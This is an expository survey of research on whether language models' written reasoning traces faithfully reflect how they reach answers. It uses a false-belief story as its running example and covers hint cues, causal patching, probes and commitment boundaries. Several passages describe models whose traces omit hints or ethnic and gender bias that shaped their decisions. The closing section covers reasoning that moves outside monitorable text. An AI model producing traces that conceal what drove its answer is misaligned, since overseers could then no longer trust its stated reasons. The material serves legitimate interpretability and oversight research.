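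Differences in the facts a model recalls can't explain every case, because in a median of 18% of the flagged pairs the model used the same facts and changed only the argument. Mara's story is useful here because the prompt contains all the facts. An investigator could ask "Will Mara look in the drawer before the jar?" and "Will Mara look in the jar before the drawer?" in separate conversations. If the model answers Yes to both and explains one answer by Mara's absence and the other by Tom's move, neither explanation can be complete.

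*Would this change your answer?* (2026) also looks for unfaithful traces without planting cues. It uses an explanation to predict how the model will act, then changes the question to check the prediction. Some traces gave a wrong cause, and others omitted an important part of the decision, so nobody could use them to predict the model's action.

### The "nudged reasoning" reply

All these tests assume that a cue which changes the answer belongs in the trace. Macar and colleagues question this, arguing that a hint may slightly bias each step of the reasoning, such as which fact the model recalls or whether it goes back to check, without ever being a reason the model considers. They call this nudged reasoning.

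Suppose that at five points in a trace the model could write "Wait, Mara was away" and so correct a drift towards "jar". If a user's remark lowers the chance of this from 30% to 20% at each point, the chance that the model never corrects itself rises from 17% to 33%. The remark almost doubles the risk of a wrong answer, even though no single sentence in the trace looks strange.

Macar and colleagues took 40 exam questions on which a professor's hint made a small reasoning model more likely to choose a wrong option. For each question, they selected a trace that ended in the hinted answer but never mentioned the hint. They then copied the trace's opening sentences, cut off at different points, into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue 100 times from each point. If the hint had influenced the answer directly and the trace had played no part, the copied sentences should not have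 changed how often the model chose the hinted option.

The more sentences they copied, the more often the model ended at the hinted answer. The rate usually climbed gradually instead of jumping at one sentence, and the model without the hint did not immediately spot anything wrong. The word "Wait" also appeared 30% less often in traces written with the hint. The results were similar when a model screened job applicants. On average, differences in what the traces contained accounted for 77.5% of the effect of the candidates' ethnicity and gender on the decision. The model apparently reached its decisions partly through biased reasoning that it wrote down.

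Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, use a pair of formulas to separate the two routes. Let *x* be the question, *x*ₕ the question with the hint, *c* and *c*ₕ the traces the model writes for *x* and *x*ₕ, and *p* the probability of the hinted answer.

- *Direct effect*: the average of *p*(*x*ₕ, *c*) − *p*(*x*, *c*). The hint is added and the trace stays the same.
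- *Indirect effect*: the average of *p*(*x*, *c*ₕ) − *p*(*x*, *c*). The trace changes and the hint is absent.

When the hint came from a professor and the trace never mentioned it, the indirect effect through the trace was above zero for all three small models studied in detail. When the hint was a metadata tag containing the answer, the direct effect was generally larger, which looks more like a model reading off the answer and justifying it afterwards.

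Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many traces per question, reasoning that a model that omits the hint only because it shortens its account should eventually mention it. With the professor's hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts was close to 90% for Gemma-3-4B but below 50% for the other two models. With metadata tags, extra attempts hardly raised the chance of a mention. Their automatic judge was poor at recognising mentions, with 36% precision and 31% recall. They repeated two of their other comparisons on traces that contained none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions.

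The reply shows that a trace which omits a hint can be part of how the model reached its answer, so it need not be a justification written afterward. The trace is still incomplete, because the hint changed the answer and a reader could not tell this from the trace. For someone checking whether a model prefers one group of job applicants, it makes little difference that the preference affected the answer through many small steps.

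The reply also doesn't cover every case. A slight influence doesn't explain why models rewarded for following a hint did so more than 99% of the time, and it fits metadata tags poorly. The high disclosure rates in Young's study also show that models can often report a hint that influenced them. It is much less certain what they can report about a faint influence, since the hint may not have served as a reason at any step.

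### A proposed cue for belief stories

None of these hint experiments used false-belief stories, so what follows is a proposal based mostly on two recent designs. *CRoS* (2026) uses open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without hints, and adds hints that point to wrong answers. A switch to the hinted answer is therefore unlikely to be an ordinary error or a lucky guess. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) presents a short account of a real dispute and, just before the question, inserts an expert's opinion about who was in the wrong.

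For Mara's story, the cue could be "A psychologist thinks Mara will look in the jar." It should come after the story and directly before the question. If Tom gave the same opinion within the story, it would be a fact about Tom, and the model might be right to use it. The control would be a sentence that names no container, such as "A psychologist has read this story." The number of times the model switches to "jar" after the control sentence shows how many switches to expect by chance.

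The story should also mention a tin that never holds the key, and on some runs the psychologist should choose the tin. A model can reach the jar through a plausible mistake about what Mara noticed, and the psychologist's choice could nudge it toward that mistake. Nothing in the story supports the tin, so if a trace concludes with the tin without citing the psychologist's choice as a reason, the model has probably invented one, which a coder can check against the numbered facts.

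The coder should record whether the trace ignores the cue, mentions it and rejects it, or relies on it. A strong model may never follow the cue on a story this short. That would show that the model resists the cue, but not whether its trace would disclose a cue it did follow, so the investigator would need stories with more characters and moves.

A second cue, the heading "False-belief task", would be closer to the shortcuts that matter here. The investigator puts it above the version in which Mara watches the move and then leaves, where the right answer is "jar", and uses "Reading task" as the control heading. A model that relies on the familiar pattern should answer "drawer" more often under the first heading. If its traces then give only Mara's absence as the reason for "drawer", they omit the cue that changed the answer. To measure how much of the change came through the reasoning, the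 investigator can copy the opening sentences of those traces into a prompt with the control heading, as Macar and colleagues did with hints.

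## Making the model answer from the selected facts alone

In all the tests so far, the model could still answer from the story, whatever its trace contained. Some researchers prevent this by having the model select the facts a character knows, then deleting the rest of the story before asking the question. They did this to improve accuracy, but it also means the answers must depend on the selected facts, so an investigator can use them to check whether a faithfulness test works.

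### Two calls instead of one

Wilf, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Think Twice*, call their version SimToM, after the theory that people understand others by simulating their position. On Mara's story it works like this:

1. **Filtering call.** The prompt contains F1 to F5 and asks which events Mara knows about, without an explanation. The model should return F1, F2 and F5.
2. **Answering call.** A new prompt contains only the returned text: "Mara puts the key in the drawer. Mara leaves the room. Mara returns." The model has to answer as Mara and choose between the drawer and the jar.

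The filtering call doesn't include the question, so the model can't pick facts to suit an answer. It does include rules, and one of the rules for ToMi is that a character in a room knows where the objects in that room are. Taken literally, this would mean Mara knows where the key is as soon as she returns, so for her story the investigator would have to limit the rule to objects she can see.

The table shows the accuracy of two models on ToMi. The last column, which is not in the paper, is again the sum of the two scores minus 100, so a model that always names the same place would get 0.

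| Model and method | False belief (%) | True belief (%) | Sum minus 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, plain question | 67.25 | 54.25 | 21.5 |
| GPT-3.5, step by step | 34.0 | 77.5 | 11.5 |
| GPT-3.5, SimToM | 81.0 | 51.0 | 32 |
| GPT-4, plain question | 25.5 | 90.75 | 16.25 |
| GPT-4, step by step | 74.25 | 61.75 | 36 |
| GPT-4, SimToM | 87.75 | 81.75 | 69.5 |

SimToM did best on false beliefs and in the last column, though with it GPT-4 scored 9 points lower on true beliefs than with the plain question. On BigToM's false-belief questions, GPT-3.5 rose from 41.0% to 70.5%, and GPT-4 only from 89.0% to 92.0%. These gains have mostly disappeared with newer models. *Mind the Perspective* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on BigToM, and the model scored 99.0% with SimToM, the same as with an ordinary step-by-step prompt.

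Most of GPT-3.5's remaining errors came from how it filtered the stories. When four paid annotators filtered them instead, GPT-3.5 answered 96% of the false-belief questions correctly on both tests.

### What deleting the story guarantees

With an ordinary trace, the model's answer follows the distribution *p*(answer | story, question, trace). In SimToM, it follows *p*(answer | selected facts, question), without the full story. The facts that the filter removed can therefore no longer influence the answer directly from the prompt, which Jia and colleagues associate with unfaithful reasoning. The model can't use Tom's move in its answer unless the selected text reveals it or the model guesses it.

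A weak filter often leaks facts the character doesn't know. In *PICTURE*, Jeon and Lee (2026) inspected GPT-3.5's filtering on 50 false-belief questions from ToMi. GPT-3.5 kept events the character didn't know about on 18% of the questions and dropped events the character did know about on 30%. A filter could also leak a fact by stating that the character doesn't know it, as in "Mara doesn't know that the key is in the jar".

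In one example, Liam is in a front yard where a radish is in a crate, and he leaves before Owen moves the radish to a bottle. The filter kept only the sentences in which Liam enters and leaves, so the answering call had to guess between "crate" and "bottle", neither of which appeared in the selected text. The model chose "bottle", the location hidden from Liam, which the answer options still listed.

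An investigator can check for this by adding places that never occur in the story, such as a shelf and a tin. A model that has only the selected facts may make mistakes, but it should not choose the jar more often than the shelf or the tin. If it does, it is getting the jar from something other than the selected facts.

The guarantee also covers only what the filter deletes. On 30 questions about real-life situations, Wilf and colleagues found that the filtering call sometimes added information, including an entirely made-up premise in one case.

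### What it leaves open

SimToM doesn't show why the filtering call kept certain facts. In Mara's story, the three facts to keep all begin with Mara's name and the two to drop begin with Tom's, so a model could filter the story perfectly by keeping every sentence that names Mara, without considering what she saw. The radish example fits this shortcut, because the filter kept only the two sentences that name Liam and dropped the fact about the crate, which he had seen. One example is weak evidence, but the version in which Mara watches the move and then leaves would test for the shortcut, because the filter should keep "Tom moves the key to the jar" and the shortcut would drop it.

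Selecting the right facts doesn't determine what the character believes, either. *Who Knows What* (2026) points out that the selection identifies the evidence she had, not what that evidence supports. If Mara comes back and finds the drawer half open, the filter should keep that fact, but the model still has to judge whether she would suspect anything.

It is also unclear whether a model that filters unprompted works the same way. The best evidence comes from a variant in which Wilf and colleagues put both steps into one prompt. GPT-3.5 had to list the events the character knows about and then answer from that list alone, but the full story was still in the prompt. Its false-belief accuracy fell from 81.0% with separate prompts to 58.75% on ToMi, below its score on the plain question, and from 70.5% to 50.75% on BigToM. It often answered with the real state of the world. The list apparently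 had limited influence on the answer, although worse lists could explain part of the drop. A free trace is similar to this list because the model also writes it with the whole story available.

A model can also identify a character's belief correctly and then fail to use it to predict what the character will do. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, tested Llama-3.1-8B on SimpleToM, which has separate questions about a character's mental state and behaviour. The model identified the mental state correctly 99.4% of the time but predicted the behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time. Reminding it of the mental state raised its accuracy on behaviour to 63.2%.

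Jeon and Lee object to deleting facts at all, because people who reason about Mara still know where the key is and have to keep that knowledge out of their answer. SimToM removes that need. Their method leaves the story in place and asks the model to write what the character does and doesn't know. With GPT-3.5, it scored 86.0% on BigToM's false-belief questions, compared with 70.4% for SimToM, and 58.1% on FANToM, compared with 27.0%. Adding a deletion step after the free reasoning cut the FANToM score to 34.6%, presumably because the model can't recover a fact that this step has wrongly removed.

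This is a good argument about accuracy, but their method doesn't guarantee that the model answers from the selected facts alone. The traces for all 50 questions they sampled mentioned what the character didn't know, yet the model could still have answered from the story. They do have some causal evidence that such statements affect answers. When they inserted "Liam does not know that" before each event Liam had missed, and did the same for other characters, false-belief accuracy rose substantially and true-belief accuracy didn't fall. But they added those statements to the story, so this doesn't show whether a statement affects the answer when the model writes it in a trace.

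### Fixing only the opening words

A much lighter intervention is to write the first sentence of the model's output and let the model continue. Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Put Ourselves in Sally's Shoes*, start the output with "Let's put ourselves in Mara's shoes", using the name of the character the question is about. They call this Shoes-of-Others prefilling. It deletes nothing from the story, so the model can still use every fact.

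They compared it with no opening words and with "Let's think step-by-step". The table gives accuracy on questions about one character's mental state.

| Model | Test | No opening (%) | Step by step (%) | Shoes of others (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | ToMATO | 65.5 | 65.1 | 67.6 |
| Mistral 7B | ToMBench | 49.3 | 48.1 | 52.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | ToMATO | 54.9 | 64.0 | 67.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | ToMBench | 49.2 | 54.6 | 59.2 |
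| Llama 3 70B | ToMATO | 81.4 | 80.0 | 83.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | ToMBench | 66.0 | 61.3 | 68.0 |

The gains over "step-by-step" are modest but appear in every row. Shinoda and colleagues chose tests in which the state of the world doesn't change, so the results may not apply to stories like Mara's.

Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell sharply when the opening words didn't name the character. With "Let's put ourselves in others' shoes", it fell from 62.8% to 29.4% on ToMATO and from 63.2% to 43.0% on ToMBench. With "shoes of others", it fell to 16.2% and 28.8%. Shinoda and colleagues conclude that the name is needed to guide the model's thoughts. But guessing among four options gives 25%, so a score of 16.2% suggests that many outputs contained no valid answer. Since only the opening words changed, the comparison shows that they affect the answer, but not that they do so through what the model then writes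 about the character's point of view.

Shinoda and colleagues also suggest that the prefix works by producing more faithful thoughts. To test this, they took questions that Llama 3 8B had answered correctly with both openings and had GPT-4o mini judge which response was more faithful. On ToMATO, the judge preferred the shoes-of-others response 18.2% of the time and the step-by-step response 14.3%, and called the rest a tie. For Llama 3 70B on ToMBench, it preferred the step-by-step responses slightly more often. The prefix tended to raise accuracy more in question categories where the judge preferred the shoes-of-others responses more often.

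None of this tests faithfulness in the sense of whether the written reasoning caused the answer. The judge's instructions were to consider "truthfulness", solve the question itself and compare the responses with its own solution, which mostly measures whether the reasoning is right. The judge could detect a response that argues for one option and then picks another, as in one example in the paper, but it couldn't determine what caused an answer. The correlation could also arise because the prefix produces better reasoning in some categories than in others, and better reasoning raises both scores. To support the claim, someone would have to edit the thoughts written after each opening and check whether answers change to match the edits more often after "Mara's shoes".

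A similar test on another task gives some reason for doubt. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) asked DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each of its steps was necessary when it judged the sentiment of a text. The average number of steps rose from 12.3 to 17.6, but their measured necessity rose only from 14.1% to 15.4%. A different prompt raised necessity from 11.9% to 20.6%, but accuracy fell from 95% to 76%.

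### Building one perspective inside another

SimToM filters the story for only one character, which isn't enough for a question like "Where does Tom think Mara will look?" In the version where Mara sees the move through the window without Tom noticing, filtering for Mara keeps the move and leads to the answer "jar", but the right answer is "drawer".

Lei and colleagues designed a method called RecToM for such questions. It would handle this one in four steps:

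1. The model translates each sentence into facts that become true (Δ⁺) and facts that stop being true (Δ⁻). A program updates the state of the world after every sentence: *s*ₜ = (*s*ₜ₋₁ \ Δₜ⁻) ∪ Δₜ⁺.
2. The model marks what Tom could observe, and the method builds his version of events. Mara at the window is not in it.
3. The method builds Mara's perspective from Tom's version instead of from the story. In that version she is away when the key moves, so her last belief, that it is in the drawer, carries forward.
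4. The question becomes "Where is the key?", and the model answers from the final state of this last perspective.

As with SimToM, the investigator would need a rule that hides the contents of the jar from Mara when she returns.

The table gives accuracy on 400 Hi-ToM questions, from zero-order to fourth-order.

| Model | Step by step (%) | SimToM (%) | RecToM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 77.75 | 89.75 | 100 |
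| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.25 | 91.25 | 98.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 90.5 | 90.75 | 100 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 76.0 | 83.75 | 99.5 |

Enforced filtering can still help a fairly recent model when beliefs are nested, but RecToM used about 6,600 tokens per question with GPT-5.4, compared with 600 for step-by-step prompting. The explicit states matter more than the program. GPT-5.4 still scored 100% when it updated the states itself, but only 93% when it kept a list of observed events and no states.

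The perfect scores are less impressive than they look because the Hi-ToM prompts include rules about who can observe what, for example that everyone notices when someone enters or leaves a room. GPT-5.4 applied those rules without error but didn't have to work them out. Zhong and colleagues could also nearly solve Hi-ToM with a single rule. On BigToM, where deciding what a character can observe takes more judgment, the model marked a branch falling from a tree as something Leonardo could observe, even though the story states that he does not notice it.

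Lei and colleagues also prove that beliefs built this way obey KD45, a standard logic of belief in which, for example, nobody believes both a statement and its negation. The proof applies to the procedure, so a model that writes freely about Tom and Mara might not obey KD45.

### A positive control for faithfulness tests

Enforced filtering provides a positive control for tests of causal dependence, a case where the effect is certain to be present. The selected facts are the model's only information about where Mara put the key and what she saw, so its answer must depend on them. If a test misses the effect here, its failure to find the effect elsewhere is not evidence that the effect is absent.

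The investigator takes stories that the model filters correctly and puts the selected facts where the trace would normally be, as the model's own reasoning. The prompt contains only the question. The investigator then makes an edit equivalent to the one planned for free traces. The filter only drops F3, so the selected facts don't include "Mara did not see the move", and the equivalent edit is to insert "Mara saw Tom move the key to the jar" before the fact that she leaves. The investigator counts how often the answer changes to "jar", and does the same for free traces with the story in the prompt, using the same model, number of runs and scoring.

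Suppose an edit changes the answer on 97% of runs with enforced filtering and 10% with free traces. The 10% is evidence that the model relies little on that part of its free traces. If the edit changes the answer on only 15% of runs with enforced filtering, the test is too insensitive to use on free traces. The edit may have left a stated conclusion in place, for instance, or the scoring may be wrong.

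A negative control is just as easy to build. The investigator keeps the story and edits the trace, but removes the trace before the model answers, so the edit can't affect the answer. Any difference in answers between the edited and unedited runs is noise.

*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) applies similar logic to faithfulness metrics. It measures a metric's *diagnosticity*, how often the metric scores a faithful explanation above an unfaithful one when the researchers know which is which.

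An early experiment shows why the choice of task matters. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) had a model split a question into smaller ones, answer each in a separate context and then combine the answers. Corrupting this reasoning changed the final answer 33.6% of the time, compared with 9.6% for ordinary traces. The rate was higher with decomposition, as expected, but about two-thirds of the answers stayed the same. One likely reason is that the questions were about general knowledge, such as which of two bands formed first, so the model could ignore a corrupted step and answer from memory. Radhakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that they had no ground truth about the model's reasoning. Mara's story is a better control because a model can't answer from memory where she put her key.

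Passing the positive control shows only that a test detects complete dependence, but a free trace may influence just some of the answers. The investigator can imitate this partial influence by using enforced filtering on a random 30% of runs and the story alone on the rest. If the answer changes on 97% of the first group and 2% of the second, the overall rate should be 0.3 × 97 + 0.7 × 2, or 30.5%. A test that reports 5% would also miss a moderate influence in free traces.

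Deleting the story in this control also leaves nothing to contradict the inserted sentence, so the model is less likely than in a free trace to write a correction such as "Wait, Mara had already left". If answers follow the edit with enforced filtering but not with free traces, the investigator still has to check whether the model ignored the edit or corrected it.

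## Comparing the trace with the model's internal computation

The tests so far change or compare text. An investigator who has a model's weights can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes for each token at each layer. The investigator can then check whether the activations contain the information in the sentence "Mara did not see the move", whether they contain it before the model writes the sentence, and whether changing it in the activations changes the answer.

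A **probe** is a small classifier trained to predict something, such as whether Mara saw the move, from a model's activations. In **activation patching**, researchers copy activations from a run on one text into a run on another and check whether the answer changes. Probes can show that information is present and when it appears, but researchers need an intervention such as patching to show that the answer depends on it.

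### How a model tracks beliefs without a trace

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) uses patching to work out how language models answer simple questions about beliefs. In a typical story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee, and the model has to say what one of them believes a container holds. Bob knows the bottle holds beer because he filled it. If the question is what he believes the cup holds, the right answer is "unknown", unless the story says he can observe Carla's actions. The prompt explains these rules and ends with "Answer:", so the model answers without writing a trace.

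Only three of the 15 models tested scored above 80% both with and without statements about who can observe whom: Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. None is a reasoning model. Most of the experiments used Llama-3-70B-Instruct, on sets of 80 stories that it had answered correctly.

The mechanism they found resembles a cloakroom ticket torn in two. One half stays with the coat, the owner keeps the other, and matching the halves later brings back the coat. The model likewise puts copies of a label in two places. One copy sits beside a piece of information in the story, and the other goes to the point where the model needs that information. Attention, the operation that moves information between tokens, matches the copies and fetches what is stored beside the first. Prakash and colleagues call this a *lookback*. For the question "What does Carla believe the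 cup contains?", it works like this:

1. **Ordering identifiers.** While reading the story, the model labels each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. Carla, the cup and the coffee are all second.
2. **Binding lookback.** At the word "coffee", the model stores the labels for Carla and the cup together with the label "second drink". When the question names Carla and the cup, copies of their labels travel to the last token of the prompt. They match the labels stored at "coffee", and the model retrieves "second drink".
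3. **Answer lookback.** The label "second drink" matches a copy at the word "coffee", and the model retrieves the word itself.

A patching experiment supports the third step. The researchers wrote another story with new drinks and the order of the characters and containers reversed, so that the right answer was "tea", the first drink in that story. They then copied the final token's activations from this story into the run on the original one. If that token held the answer itself, the model should output "tea". If it held only the label "first drink", the model should look up the first drink in the original story and output "beer", which is not the right answer to either question. Patching any layer from 34 to 52 produced "beer", and patching after layer 56 produced "tea" in all 80 cases.

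To test the second step, the researchers swapped what the model had stored at the two drinks, and the answer switched to the other drink. Swapping the labels at the characters and containers had the same effect, but only when the researchers held the activations at the drinks fixed. Otherwise, both copies of the labels changed together and still matched.

A third lookback handles what one character can see of another's actions. When the story says that Bob can observe Carla, the model forms a label for that relation. Later tokens use a copy of it to retrieve information about Carla, which lets the model answer "coffee" to a question about Bob. Prakash and colleagues call this the *visibility lookback*. They tested it with pairs of stories that differed in whether one character could observe the other:

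- Copying the activations of the sentence about who can observe whom changed "unknown" to the name of the drink in layers 10 to 23.
- Copying the activations of the question and answer tokens did so after layer 31.
- In the layers between, neither worked alone but both together did, as one would expect if the model matches the two copies there.

It is less certain what the visibility lookback retrieves. Prakash and colleagues think it retrieves the observed character's ordering identifier, because blocking attention to the earlier sentences disrupted the answers, but stories with two characters are not enough to determine this.

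The table puts the results for Llama-3-70B in order. The model has 80 layers.

| Information | Where the model holds it | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Who can observe whom | The sentence that states it | 10–23 |
| Labels for character and container | Their names in the story | 20–34 |
| Those labels, tied to "first drink" or "second drink" | The drinks in the story | 33–38 |
| "First drink" or "second drink" as the answer | The last token of the prompt | 34–52 |
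| The name of the drink | The last token of the prompt | After 56 |

### The mechanism applied to Mara's key

In Mara's story, F1 would link Mara and the key to the drawer, and F3 would link Tom and the key to the jar. A question about Mara and the key would match the labels stored at "drawer". If the story said that Mara could see what Tom did, the visibility lookback would bring in Tom's label, and the model could retrieve "jar".

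The restaurant stories differ from Mara's in important ways, though. Bob and Carla handle separate containers, so what Bob learns about the cup never conflicts with what he believes about the bottle. In Mara's story, once she watches Tom, the model has two locations for the same key and must use the later one. The restaurant stories also state who can observe whom, while a reader of Mara's story has to infer from F2 that she missed the move.

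The evidence that the model tracks beliefs comes mainly from the visibility experiments. When neither character can see the other, "What does Bob believe the bottle contains?" has the same answer as "What did Bob put in the bottle?" Experiments with that setup show that the model links people, things and properties, which it needs to do for many tasks. This fits the finding of Sahin and colleagues, who studied the same Qwen model, that much of the machinery for false beliefs also handles outdated photographs.

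BigToM's stories are closer to Mara's because something changes and the character either notices or doesn't. When Prakash and colleagues patched the relevant sentence between true-belief and false-belief versions, Llama-3-70B switched to the other answer. Patching that sentence alone worked until about layer 17, and patching the question worked after layer 26, much as in the restaurant stories. The researchers call this evidence preliminary because BigToM's stories don't allow all of their experiments.

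### Reporting, repeating or bypassing the computation

A model can therefore keep track of who saw what without writing any of it down. If a reasoning model does this while reading Mara's story, its later sentence "Mara did not see the move" could relate to that computation in several ways. The trace could *report* the computation, stating its result while the answer still comes directly from the model's reading of the story. The trace could *repeat* it, with the model working out Mara's position again in writing and answering from what it wrote. Or the trace could *bypass* it, for example if the model recognises a standard false-belief story and gives the usual answer. Reporting corresponds roughly to a common cause, and repeating to a causal chain.

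Patching could help to tell these apart. Suppose the story contains the sentence "Mara cannot see what Tom does", and the investigator has found where the model stores that fact. Three interventions would then be useful:

- Patch the stored fact to "can see" before the trace begins. If the model now writes that Mara saw the move, its written statement depends on the stored fact.
- Keep the original trace, hold its activations fixed, and patch the fact only where the model reads it directly from the story. If the answer becomes "jar", the model is using the story without going through the trace.
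- Leave the story alone and patch the activations at "Mara did not see the move" in the trace. If the answer becomes "jar", it depends on what the model holds at that point in the trace.

The first patch has to replace only a small part of the sentence's activations. Replacing all of them would amount to rewriting the story, which doesn't require access to the model's internals.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane ran something like the third intervention on their puzzles about invented words, and the answers usually followed the patched step. Prakash and colleagues used patching on stories about beliefs but did not let the model write a trace. Someone would have to combine the two experiments to learn whether a sentence about Mara's view reports, repeats or bypasses the computation.

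### When the answer becomes fixed

Another approach is to examine when the model settles on an answer, rather than how it tracks beliefs. If the answer "drawer" is fixed before the model writes about Mara's absence, that sentence is very unlikely to have produced the answer.

*Beyond the Commitment Boundary* cuts each trace after every sentence and makes the model answer at once. If *p*ᵢ is the model's confidence in its answer after *i* sentences, the contribution of sentence *i* is

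Δᵢ = *p*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ₋₁

The *commitment boundary* is the sentence with the largest Δᵢ. The researchers tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-4-26B on competition mathematics, logic puzzles and graduate-level science questions, but not on belief stories. Confidence in the final answer usually rose suddenly rather than gradually. In 3,119 traces from gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Gemma often reached the boundary after 13% to 23% of the trace, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. After the boundary, the final answer's probability stayed high, even though the models often expressed doubt and rechecked their work.

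In some traces, the model made one or more confident guesses before the boundary and later abandoned them. On the MATH-500 problems, such traces from gpt-oss-20b were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer. If a model confidently guessed "jar" in a belief story and later changed its answer to "drawer", that would be good evidence that it was still working out the answer as it wrote.

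The researchers also changed numbers in the traces of gpt-oss-20b. When they altered 20% of the numbers up to the boundary and removed the rest of the trace, the model kept its answer in 61% of runs. When they altered 20% of the numbers after the boundary and kept everything before it, the model kept its answer in 95% of runs. With half the numbers altered, these figures fell to 27% and 72%. So the later steps add little when unaltered, but corrupting half their numbers still changed more than a quarter of the answers. The corrupted text may have included the stated answer, which some models copy.

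These results don't carry over directly to Mara's story, because the researchers kept only traces that made a large difference and dropped every case the model got right without a trace. A strong model would probably get Mara's story right without one, so its answer may be fixed before the first sentence of the trace. Investigators looking for a boundary need harder belief stories.

Finding the boundary this way requires forcing the model to answer after every sentence. The researchers therefore trained probes to detect from the activations whether the model had no answer yet, a temporary one or its final one. Stopping where the probe placed the boundary shortened MATH-500 traces by a median of 35% for gpt-oss-20b, 48% for Qwen3-14B and 55% for Gemma, with little loss of accuracy. Gemma's probe was the least reliable, missing the boundary in 25% of traces and stopping before it in 16%.

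### Comparing the decoded answer with the written text

*Reasoning Theater*, a paper from Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, compares what a model's activations and its trace so far reveal about its final answer. At points throughout a trace, the researchers predicted the final answer in three ways. They trained a probe to read it from the activations, forced the model to answer immediately, and asked another language model to guess it from the trace's text alone. If the first two methods do better than the third, the model has an answer that its trace does not yet show. Goodfire calls such reasoning "performative", but does not mean that the model is trying to deceive anyone.

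The tests used DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS-120B and smaller models trained on R1's outputs. The questions came from MMLU-Redux, which covers many school and university subjects, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Neither includes belief stories. On easier MMLU-Redux questions that mostly require recall, the probe and the forced answers were often right from the start, while the model reading the text became accurate later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started with low accuracy and improved together, so the text tracked the model's progress toward an answer. Smaller models, for which the same questions are harder, used more of the trace to reach an answer.

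The table shows the effect of stopping a trace once the probe was confident, which for DeepSeek-R1 meant 95% confidence.

| Measure | Model | Easier questions (MMLU) | Harder questions (GPQA-Diamond) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens saved | DeepSeek-R1 | 67.7% | 33.4% |
| Share of tokens saved | GPT-OSS | 61.3% | 26.1% |
| Share of original accuracy kept | DeepSeek-R1 | 96.7% | 100.8% |
| Share of original accuracy kept | GPT-OSS | 94.9% | 98.2% |

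Goodfire puts more weight on question difficulty, and *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* puts more on model family. They may disagree partly because Goodfire found the largest gap on questions that a model could answer without a trace, and the second study left those questions out.

Remarks such as "Wait" were twice as common in responses where the probe was less confident, but individual remarks did not reliably coincide with a change in the probe's prediction. If a trace contains "Wait, Mara had already left", the model may well have been unsure at some point, but the remark doesn't show that its answer changed there.

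Both studies decode only the answer. That isn't enough for a belief story, because a model that always names the first container might also settle on "drawer" early. An investigator would need separate probes for where the key is, what Mara saw and where she thinks it is. Earlier work by Wentao Zhu and colleagues suggests this is possible. They found that simple probes could decode different characters' beliefs from a model's activations, and that changing those representations substantially changed the model's performance on theory-of-mind questions.

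### What probes and patching can miss

A probe can find information that the model does not use. If a model's input includes F3, its activations will probably encode the key's real location when it answers "drawer". Decoding "jar" from those activations does not show that "jar" is a candidate answer. Similarly, decoding "Mara did not see the move" does not show that the answer depends on that information.

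A powerful probe may also compute part of the answer itself. Goodfire's best probes combined activations from many positions and predicted the final answer on MMLU with 88% accuracy, averaged over the whole trace. Probes that read a single token reached at most 32%, little better than the 25% expected from guessing. The answer may be spread across many tokens, or the larger probe may be combining information that the model has not yet combined. Forced answers help check this because the model itself has to produce the answer.

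A different weakness of patching is that replacing all the activations at a token can change more than the fact of interest. To address this in Llama-3-70B, Prakash and colleagues searched for a small part of the activations that carried each label and patched only that part, with similar results. They lacked the computing power to repeat this on the other two models, where they patched whole activations.

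Their mechanism may also be narrower than it looks, since they found it in templated stories that the models had answered correctly. All three models could still handle stories with three characters, three containers and three drinks when no character could see another, and the same lookbacks appeared in Qwen2.5-14B. But when the stories described who could observe whom, none of the models was consistently right, so there was no working mechanism to study. A different process may produce wrong answers, which are often the ones investigators most want to explain.

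A mechanism that generalises to new stories can still be hard to find in them. In BigToM, Llama-3-70B seemed to use the same kinds of label as in the restaurant stories, but stored them in different parts of its activations. A probe trained to detect "did not see" in stories about Bob and Carla might therefore fail on Mara's story even if the model represents the same fact there. Before treating that failure as evidence that the fact is absent, the investigator should check that the probe works on similar stories where the fact is known to matter.

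### Reasoning outside the text

In *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, Hashim (2026) explains that a model can work out only a limited amount in each step of computation, so it writes down an intermediate result and reads it back in for the next step. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) considers this limit one of the main reasons that traces are informative, because on difficult tasks the model has to put some of its reasoning into text.

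Lookbacks use much of the model's depth. Llama-3-70B had passed through more than 50 of its 80 layers by the time it had labeled the characters, linked them to the drinks, found the right label and fetched the word. A question about what Tom thinks Mara thinks may need further lookups in sequence. If the model runs out of layers, it will have to write down an intermediate result or get the answer wrong. The failures with three characters might be an example of this, though they could have other causes.

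Some designs give a model more depth without making it write more tokens. In a *looped transformer*, or a model with *recurrent depth*, the activations pass through the same layers several times before the model produces the next token. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model architectures, cites Nanbeige4.2-3B, which sends each token through its 22 layers twice, for 44 layer applications. Ouro-Thinking 2.6B uses 48 layers four times, for 192. Both models can still write a trace, but looping adds computation between written tokens.

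More loops seem to help with some tasks more than others. In one 3.5-billion-parameter model that Raschka describes, performance on a text-completion test levelled off after about eight loops, while mathematics and programming benefited from more. In another study, looping improved multi-step mathematics but hardly affected how much a model could memorise. If questions about nested beliefs are like multi-step problems, a looped model might answer more of them without writing a trace.

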